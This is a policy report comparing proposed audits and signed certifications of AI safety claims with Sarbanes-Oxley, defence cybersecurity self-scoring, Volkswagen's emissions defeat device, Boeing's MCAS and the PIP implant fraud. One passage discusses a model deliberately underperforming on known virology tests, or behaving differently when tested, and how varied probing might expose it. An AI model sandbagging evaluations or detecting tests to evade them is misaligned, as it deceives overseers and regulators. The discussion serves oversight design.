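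It is harder to say whether the Gujarat remedy would work for AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other industries or countries, and AI differs from textile dyeing in several important ways.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so a plant could not predict which auditor it would get, and no auditor depended on one plant. If three auditors served five AI developers, the auditors and developers would soon all know each other. An auditor assigned at random might still go easy on a developer in the hope of getting consulting work or a job. If the five developers were each audited once a year, rechecking 20% of audits would mean repeating one audit a year, which would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. It would make more sense to recheck parts of every audit.

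Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. An engineering college can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second laboratory could recheck the virology score in the bioweapon claim even more exactly, because a saved model does not change from week to week as a factory's smoke does. But if a second auditor disagreed about whether a score of 40% amounts to "no meaningful help", this would not show that the first had been dishonest. Paying auditors to match the second opinion could even encourage them to give the conventional answer instead of their own.

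AI audits may also have less room for improvement than audits in Gujarat, which were very corrupt. METR has publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, even though Anthropic set the terms of its work. Commercial auditors with fees at stake might be less independent, but they have little track record yet.

Finally, a plant in Gujarat that failed an honest audit could have its electricity cut off. For a large developer, the fines in state AI laws are a far milder penalty. More truthful audits would still inform customers and investors, but developers would have less reason than the plants did to change their practices.

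## What Sarbanes-Oxley shows about signatures and audits

American accounting is the closest parallel to signed AI safety claims and offers two decades of data. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the top executives of US public companies must vouch for their companies' internal controls, with their careers and fortunes at stake. Only some companies must also pay an auditor to test those controls, so researchers can compare a signature alone with a signature plus an audit.

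### The sworn statements of 2002

The SEC's order of June 27, 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of each large company to swear that the company's recent reports were materially truthful and complete, or to state under oath the facts that made such a statement incorrect. Either way, they had to say whether the board's audit committee had reviewed the statement. Most had until August 14. The SEC published the statements, so an officer could not stay silent without investors being able to see it.

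If the oaths told investors something new, share prices should have moved when executives swore them. Economists test this with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then calculate how far it departed from that pattern on the day of the event:

*abnormal return* = *r* − (*α* + *β* × *m*)

Here *r* is the share's return that day and *m* is the market's. The share's past behaviour gives *α*, its usual drift, and *β*, its sensitivity to the market. If a share that normally matches the market rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

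*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies with the August 14 deadline and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react significantly when executives certified, or on August 15 when executives had failed to certify. Only a handful of companies had failed to certify, and investors already knew that most of them were in trouble or had unreliable accounts.

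Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order, on the theory that outsiders find banks unusually hard to judge. All 42 certified on time, and on the day they certified, their shares gained an average of 0.3% to 0.6% more than the market model predicted. The gain came mainly from banks that certified before the deadline and was related to features that make a bank hard to judge, such as risky lending.

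Both results could be right, since an oath should matter most in industries where outsiders have the least information. That would be encouraging for AI, where outsiders know very little. But a small effect in one industry, when there was none across all industries, could also be chance. Hirtle also found no sign that the most opaque banks had certified earliest, which leaves a gap in her explanation.

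Neither study shows whether the oath made anyone more honest. The order covered reports that companies had already published, so it came too late to deter any falsehoods in them. It could still have prompted executives to recheck their figures, but share prices would not necessarily reflect that. The SEC estimated that each statement would take about 25 hours to prepare, which is enough time to question the finance staff but not to repeat an audit.

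### Who has gone to prison for a false certificate

Section 906 makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate. The first convictions under it came in March 2003, when two former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, Weston Smith and William Owens, pleaded guilty to breaking the certification rules, among other offences. Their chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was charged with three section 906 counts. The jury acquitted him, though fifteen former executives had already pleaded guilty over the $2.7 billion fraud, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*.

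The finance chiefs could hardly deny what they knew, but prosecutors had to prove Scrushy's knowledge largely through subordinates who had admitted to lying. The standard of proof also mattered. It is lower in a shareholders' lawsuit than in a criminal case, and in 2009 an Alabama judge hearing such a lawsuit held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors did better against Brian Block, the finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties. A jury convicted him in 2017 for inflating a measure that investors use to value such companies, and he received 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction on charges including conspiracy, securities fraud and two counts of false certification. Like the HealthSouth finance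 chiefs, Block had worked on the false figures himself.

There seems to be no official count of section 906 convictions. The Department of Justice reported 1,236 corporate fraud convictions in the five years after it set up a task force in 2002, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. The department's partial list of charges includes securities fraud and the backdating of stock options, but not false certification. Executives did face prison in those years, but mostly under laws that did not depend on a certificate.

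One reason is that the certificate rarely adds much to a fraud case. A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the false-certification charge "just another variation on the basic charge the CEO committed fraud". Both charges require proof that the executive knew the accounts were false, so a prosecutor who can prove false certification can usually prove fraud as well.

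The SEC could use the civil certification rules more widely, for example against officers who signed without making proper checks, but it has seldom done so. The law professor Marc Steinberg accuses the SEC of neglecting the certification requirement. He describes relatively few enforcement actions in more than two decades, and almost none against the chief executives and chief financial officers of the large US companies in the S&P 500.

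A certification offence would overlap less with existing law in AI than it does in accounting. A developer that lies about a virology test in a blog post may have defrauded nobody, particularly if it has no outside shareholders. A false certificate might then be the only basis for a criminal charge. But the HealthSouth cases suggest that the offence would work best against the people who handled the results, rather than a chief executive who relied on their word.

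### What an audit of controls adds

Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess each year whether their company's controls over financial reporting work, and to publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains that in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies from the audit if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. Many newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

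In data for 2021 to 2024, the SEC found only two cases in which managers and auditors disagreed about whether a company's controls worked. This does not show that auditors are redundant, because managers and auditors tell each other what they find before either publishes anything, so the published reports do not show who found a problem.

Bedard and Graham (2011) used internal records from several large audit firms to study who detected flaws in companies' financial reporting controls in the early years of section 404. The records covered clients with annual revenue of up to $1 billion. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the flaws that remained unrepaired at the end of the year, usually by testing the controls. Managers often rated a flaw as less serious than the auditor did, which matters because companies are required to disclose only the most serious class, material weaknesses.

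The three-quarters figure probably overstates the auditors' share, since it leaves out flaws that managers found and fixed during the year. Some managers may also have searched less because they knew an auditor was coming. Still, the auditors found many flaws that the people responsible for the controls had missed or left for someone else to find. Testing a control means checking that it works, for instance by tracing a sample of payments to see whether anyone approved them.

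The SEC published newer figures in its proposal to cut back the audit requirement, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (May 2026). The restatement figures in the table exclude newly listed companies that qualify for the temporary exemption.

| Company size | Auditor tests controls? | Managers reported a material weakness, 2021–24 | Of those with a weakness in 2024, share that reported one four years running | Later restated a year's accounts over a material error, 2021–23 |
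|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Medium | Yes, with some exemptions | 15.7% | 29.7% | 4.8% |
| Small | No | 41.8% | 69.1% | 5.4% |

Managers of small companies very often admit to material weaknesses, even though no auditor tests their controls. But they seem to lack the means or the will to fix these weaknesses, since more than two-thirds of the small companies with a weakness in 2024 had reported one every year since 2021. An AI developer could likewise certify truthfully every year that it had no reliable way to check which version of a model its staff had tested.

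The table cannot show how much of the difference is due to audits. Small companies have fewer accountants and less money, so they would probably have weaker controls under any rules. Their restatement rate is barely higher than that of medium-sized companies, but the SEC notes that many small companies have little or no revenue, which leaves less to misstate.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to estimate the exemption's cost by looking for exempt companies that probably had ineffective controls but reported effective ones. Between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but those that misreported their controls lost an estimated $719 million in operating performance because they left the problems unrepaired. Their share prices also stayed too high, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

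Adding these two costs together would overstate the total, because much of the $935 million was a transfer between investors. When someone buys an overpriced share, the seller gains what the buyer loses. The $719 million alone still exceeds the savings, but that figure relies on a statistical model to estimate which companies were hiding problems, and the savings in fees are easier to estimate.

Other researchers have found that audits of small companies add less. Regulators introduced section 404 in stages, so some small companies began with both the managers' report and the audit, and others with only the managers' report. Kinney and Shepardson (2011) compared the two groups and found that disclosure of material weaknesses rose in both, while audit fees rose much more at the companies that needed the extra audit. They concluded that a managers' report combined with an ordinary audit of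 the accounts might be a cost-effective alternative for small companies.

*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies with a market value below $150 million. When companies exempt from control audits had to start publishing managers' reports, their risk of a material misstatement fell more than it did at small companies that had both the reports and the audits. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative benefit of managers' reports alone, because the audited companies had started earlier and may already have made the easiest improvements.

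*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2020 exemption. Most of the exempted companies stopped having their controls audited. Compared with companies that still needed the audit, they showed no significant change in how often they disclosed weaknesses or in the quality of their accounts. But these companies had been through control audits before, and good controls may take years to decay.

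The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ge and colleagues were searching for the minority of companies that hide a problem, while the other researchers compared averages. If one exempt company in twenty conceals a serious flaw, the average for all exempt companies may hardly change. A regulator might accept that in accounting, but in frontier AI the one developer in twenty that conceals a serious flaw is the main concern, so the averages are a poor guide.

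Companies can also choose which group they belong to. The SEC cites evidence that in the Act's early years an unusual number of companies stayed just below the $75 million threshold, apparently to avoid the audit. Comparisons across the threshold may therefore partly reflect differences between companies that avoid audits and those that don't. The AI laws in Illinois and California also have a threshold, $500 million in revenue, and a developer approaching it might arrange its business to stay below it.

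### Clean reports before a restatement

Companies often fail to disclose weaknesses in their financial controls, even when auditors check those controls. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and that, later evidence indicated, had material weaknesses when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness fell over the period studied.

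Companies seem to have left some weaknesses unreported because of their incentives. They were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from investors or paid their auditor large fees for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had done more work, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. These are correlations, but they resemble what happened in Gujarat, where auditors reported less pollution at plants that chose and paid them. The need for capital is a particular worry in AI because developers raise enormous sums.

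Control audits could catch a larger share of serious flaws than the third that Rice and Weber found, because they could study only companies that later restated. That excludes many companies that repaired a flaw after auditors exposed it. Suppose that 100 companies have a serious flaw and auditors expose 70 of them. Most of those 70 repair the flaw in time, and only 10 later restate. Of the 30 whose flaws the auditors missed, 21 restate. A researcher who studies the 31 restatements will find that only 10, or 32%, had given warning, although the auditors caught 70% of the flaws. These numbers are invented, and the true detection rate could also be low. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

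Investors should pay attention when auditors fail a company's controls. Compliance Week's *Study Asserts Link Between Control Weaknesses, Fraud* describes research from two Texas universities that found a significant association between these failed audits and later discoveries of fraud. The link came from general weaknesses that gave managers an opportunity to cheat, rather than from faults in a single account. For an AI developer, a general weakness might be that the product team can overrule the safety team without leaving a record.

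Companies may have good reason not to report weaknesses in their internal controls. In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. The American Accounting Association, which published the research, reports that the companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had wrongly reported good controls.

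The researchers think companies that disclosed weaknesses faced more penalties because their managers could not later claim ignorance. Another possible explanation is that these companies had worse problems and would have faced more penalties anyway. If the researchers are right, the law in practice gave managers an incentive not to look for weaknesses, as economic models predict. An AI law could reduce this problem by treating a disclosed gap more leniently than a hidden one, provided the developer then closed it.

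### How much fraud comes to light

Auditors are only one of many groups that might expose a false claim. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

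Money seems to have influenced who came forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against government programmes can receive a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may also differ in other ways. California's SB 53 does not offer AI employees a share of any fine.

The counts include only frauds that someone discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, to estimate how many stay hidden. In 2002 Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts with suspicion. If these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra frauds found among them indicate how many usually go undetected. The economists concluded that only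 about one corporate fraud in three is discovered, and that roughly 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

The one-in-three detection estimate is too low for other companies if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, and too high if the new auditors still missed some frauds. The data also come mostly from before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect.

If a company has a one-in-three chance of being caught, and is always punished when caught, a fine would have to exceed three times the gain to deter a purely selfish company. For a developer that gained $50 million from a false safety claim, the fine would have to exceed $150 million. The chance of detection may well be lower in AI, because accounting fraud tends to surface when a company runs out of cash, while no similar event reliably exposes a false safety claim about bioweapons.

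### When auditors sign in their own names

Auditors also sign, and countries differ over whether a named person must do so. Traditionally, the audit firm signs the opinion in its own name. Britain began requiring the partner in charge to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with companies abroad. After the change, British companies made fewer unexplained accounting adjustments and were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, which can be a sign of manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, which express reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work or wanted payment for the added risk.

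The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit on a form filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the partner does not have to sign the audit report. Sarbanes-Oxley created the PCAOB to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared audits before and after the rule took effect, with several groups of unaffected companies as controls, and found little evidence that the rule changed audit quality or fees.

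The difference between the rules is one plausible explanation, since a name on a separate form is easier to ignore than a signature under an opinion. But American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and frequent lawsuits, so naming them may have added little pressure. The British change also came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and comparisons with other countries can only partly correct for that. Both teams inferred audit quality from patterns in clients' accounts, because nobody can observe it directly.

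The July text of the FRONTIER Act is closer to the British rule, because the lead auditor or partner would personally sign. AI auditors would also be in a weaker position than accountants, because no established inspectorate reviews their work. Supervision of US accounting is still increasing. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that a new standard for audit firms' internal quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026, after the SEC approved final amendments in November.

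### What control audits cost, and the plan to cut them

Companies do not report the cost of a control audit separately, so all estimates are rough. In 2019 the SEC estimated it at $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office later found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year they lost their exemption. Staff time and consultants add to this. A survey for an earlier SEC study put the total first-year cost at $759,000, some of it one-off.

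The GAO also found that smaller companies pay less in total than larger ones but more relative to their size. This objection is weaker for AI, because most of the new laws cover only very large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that moderately deep AI audits start at $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold.

The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily bought a control audit in 2024. Managers may have been right that it was not worth the money to them, but they do not bear all the losses when investors rely on bad accounts. In a survey from 2008 and 2009, corporate insiders who answered the question thought the benefits exceeded the costs, though many skipped it. AI developers would have even less reason to volunteer, since most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are neither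 shareholders nor customers.

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt about 1,600 more companies from control audits, roughly 60% of those that need one now. Only companies with at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors would still need one, up from thresholds as low as $75 million. Accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees (Umesh 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). That is about $250,000 per company, close to the other estimates.

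The SEC argues that the companies it would newly exempt from the audit are better established than those already exempt, and that analysts and the press watch them more closely. It estimates that all companies below the new threshold make up only about 6% of the market by value. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler rules in principle, objected in a comment letter that about 81% of companies would be exempt from the audit by default. He also argued that Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

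A company now has to report to the SEC for 12 months before it can count as a large filer. The proposal would extend this to 60 months, whatever the company's size. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, would not need an audit of its financial controls until about the end of 2031. Until then, its chief executive and finance chief would still have to certify those controls every quarter, but no auditor would have to test them. The SEC's 6% estimate uses 2024 filings, so it does not include Anthropic, whose share offering alone raised more than $90 billion.

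## Self-certification and outside checks in other industries

Unlike financial accounts, AI safety claims describe how a machine behaves. Defence contractors, carmakers, aircraft builders and makers of medical implants also vouch for technical facts that their customers cannot easily check. Settlements and court cases record how some of those statements turned out to be false and who discovered this.

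### Defence contractors that scored themselves

Since 2017, US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet a federal security standard with 110 requirements. Since late 2020, they have also had to report a compliance score to the Pentagon. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, with a lowest possible score of −203. The government checked few of these scores.

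The scores were not sworn statements, but a company is still liable under the False Claims Act if it bills the government while knowingly breaking important terms of its contract. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the Act covers some carelessness that would not count as perjury. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP admitted both facts when it settled with the government for $4.6 million in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the company had met only 22% of the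 requirements. The scoring rules give almost no credit for a partly met requirement, so a lenient scorer and a strict one could honestly differ by many points. MORSECORP's delay is harder to excuse, because it left the old score in place for eleven months and corrected it three months after receiving a subpoena.

The consultant reported its accurate findings to MORSECORP, not to the Pentagon. Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, sued on the government's behalf in January 2023, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* describes. The False Claims Act gives people who bring such lawsuits a share of the proceeds, and Berich was due $851,000. An outside test of the bioweapon claim would have the same weakness as the consultant's report if only the developer saw the result. The July text of the FRONTIER Act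 avoids this by requiring licensed verifiers to report to the government and the developer at the same time.

A second contractor, LOGZONE of Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that LOGZONE paid $507,144 without admitting liability, although the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* calls the failure knowing. No whistleblower was involved. The assessors' finding led directly to the case, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

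Half of LOGZONE's payment was restitution, so the company paid twice what the government said it had lost. If a contractor gains as much from a false score as the government loses, paying double deters a purely selfish contractor only if the chance of punishment is above 50%. The real chance was probably far lower. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's settlement as only the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that began in 2021. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), government assessors had examined 357 companies by October 2024, while the department expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment.

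Good figures on how many contractors would fail are scarce. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which the Pentagon's inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors it examined. Those ten may not be typical of the thousands of companies in the defense industry.

Surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, give a confusing picture. Contractors' average self-reported score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, MeriTalk reports, then jumped to +51 in the latest results. Only 67% of those surveyed had submitted a score. The share highly confident in their own assessments fell from 89% to 65% over the past year, and just 1% considered themselves fully ready for an outside assessment, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

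Contractors' security may have improved even as they learned how much they still had to do. But their incentive to overstate their compliance has also grown. Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026* explains that contractors could once satisfy the rules by reporting even a poor score, but now must show that they fully meet the requirements to be eligible for contracts.

### Outside assessors, required and then suspended

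The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from what it called a "self-attestation" model. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many of those covered by a set of 110 security requirements would have to hire an accredited assessor every three years. The assessor would read the company's policies, interview staff and test some of the security measures. Government assessors would examine companies on the highest-priority programmes.

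CMMC also requires a senior company official to affirm compliance after each assessment and every year, and the company's certified status lapses if nobody does. The assessor establishes whether the company complied at the time of the assessment, and the official is responsible for compliance between assessments. AI developers change their models far more often than CMMC's three-yearly assessments take place, so a law could divide the work the same way. An auditor would examine the model and its safeguards, and an officer would certify at each update that nothing the auditor had relied on had changed.

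The first phase, which requires self-assessments and affirmations, began on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were due to become widespread a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13, 2026. It told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors therefore continued to score themselves past the November date, with an official's affirmation and occasional government checks. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined possible reforms in October. One option was a narrower restart, but none had been approved at the end of the month, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

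The Pentagon's main reason was the burden on small companies. In the suspension memo, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to recruit more suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Davies also said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

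Certified assessors were in short supply, but the shortage was easing. CSIS counts 633 in late 2025. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment companies, reports that by August 2026 there were more than 1,100 and about 2,000 contractors had passed. The Pentagon had forecast only 808 outside assessments in the programme's first two years.

The argument about cost mixes the expense of being assessed with the expense of meeting the security standard. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration's figure of up to $594,000 includes the cost of meeting the standard, which contractors handling this information have had to do since 2017. Hive Systems reports that many respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments complained about software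 licences and documentation. More than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but many of them were companies that would have had to pay for assessments.

The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, so its admission about its own failings is more persuasive than its arguments. It told the Pentagon that its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that outsiders later supplied. It explained that security staff who report a flaw to their bosses may be reporting their own poor work. The engineer who ran the virology test would face the same conflict when asked to sign an attestation about it.

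A shortage of assessors may be a bigger obstacle for AI than cost. Checking passwords and access rules is a well-established trade, but few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### The software form

The federal government tried relying on signed statements for ordinary software, with hardly any checking. After Russian hackers slipped malicious code into SolarWinds updates, the White House budget office told agencies in 2022 to buy only from software makers that attested to secure development practices. The cybersecurity agency CISA published the form in March 2024. A chief executive, or an employee authorized to bind the company, had to sign that the company followed practices such as protecting the computers it used to build its software. A wilful lie could be a crime under the general federal law on false statements.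 Companies could submit an approved assessor's findings instead.

President Biden ordered CISA in January 2025 to start checking the attestations against evidence from the companies. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. On January 23, 2026, the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself, though agencies may still ask for the form. The office called the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The office also wanted each agency to set rules suited to its own risks, including hardware risks, which the form did not cover.

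"Unproven" was a fair description, but partly because nobody had run the necessary checks. Comparing even 50 signed forms with the companies' actual practices would have given officials some idea of how reliable the signed statements were. The form seems to have led to no public prosecution, which could mean that companies told the truth or that nobody investigated.

### Volkswagen and the known test

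Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company applies with its own test results and states that its cars comply, and the agency repeats some of the tests. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, issued in September 2015, the software used clues including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The cars cleaned their exhaust fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen sold more than half a million such cars in the United States, starting in 2008.

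Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them to measure the exhaust of diesel cars in everyday driving. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. In results published in May 2014, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

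The researchers had found a discrepancy but did not know its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It recalled cars for a repair, but California's regulators found that the repair did not work. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison, and a manager who had misled regulators, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. A German court convicted four more former employees in 2025.

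Volkswagen cheated the official test because it knew what the test looked like. The laboratory was independent and its measurements were accurate, so a more honest tester or better instruments would not have caught the company. Keeping the date secret would not have helped, because the software would have recognised the rollers on any day. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same gas under conditions the software did not treat as a test. The European Union has since added road tests to its own approval procedure.

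A developer could game a known virology test in a similar way, by training its model to do badly on multiple-choice questions about viruses. New questions in the same format might not reveal this, but a tester who posed as a student asking for help with an experiment might. A model may also behave differently when tested even if nobody designed it to. Outside checks are often harder with AI than they were with Volkswagen, because anyone could obtain one of its cars, but only the developer can provide a model with its safeguards removed.

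Regulators could also threaten to keep the next year's cars off the market, which put far more pressure on Volkswagen than an academic report could. No US agency yet has a similar routine power over AI models.

### Boeing and the delegated check

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

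Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, where it could act soon after take-off. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change. It approved a short course with no simulator time and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it.

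Two crashes exposed the problem. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. Airlines kept flying the aircraft after the first crash while Boeing worked on new software, even though an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the aircraft's lifetime.

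In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the total was compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one person, chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. In November 2016 he had discovered the low-speed change in a simulator and written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

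A company can admit deception to avoid a trial, but to convict an individual, prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when different people each know only some of the facts. Boeing's engineers knew what the software did, and Forkner knew what the regulator believed. An AI developer could divide knowledge in the same way if one team tested the model, a second adjusted the filters and a third wrote to the government. Sub-certification, in which each team gives a signed answer, could reduce this problem.

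The case against Boeing itself also ended without a conviction. The government decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed, and another settlement led to the dismissal of the charge in November 2025.

Outside inspectors would not necessarily have done better. The FAA's own specialists did not know that MCAS had changed, so they had no reason to ask about it. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

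### PIP and the announced visit

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Under European law it signed a declaration that the implants met safety requirements, and it hired the private German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its design file and quality system. From about 2001 it filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

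TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2006, according to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice. It announced every visit in advance, and in that period it never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. Invoices could have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

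French surgeons noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. Government inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that European rules had not required it to test implants. The European Court largely agreed about the rules, holding that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to investigate if it saw evidence that a product might not comply. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris nevertheless found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

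An auditor can follow the rules on inspections and still miss a fraud that a simple check of invoices might have revealed. The European Union now requires certifiers of medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. An AI auditor who visited on an agreed date and read only the test reports a developer had prepared could miss a fraud much as TÜV Rheinland did.

### What exposed the falsehoods, and how long it took

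| Case | Who vouched | Who checked | What exposed it | Time to exposure | Who paid or went to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | The company | A consultant it had hired | Its head of security | 2 years | The company |
| LOGZONE | The company | Government assessors, later | Their assessment | 2 to 3 years | The company |
| Volkswagen | The company | Official laboratories | Outside road tests | Over 5 years, and 7 to a confession | The company and several employees |
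| Boeing | The company and employees acting for the FAA | The FAA | A fatal crash | About 2 years | The company; the only person charged was acquitted |
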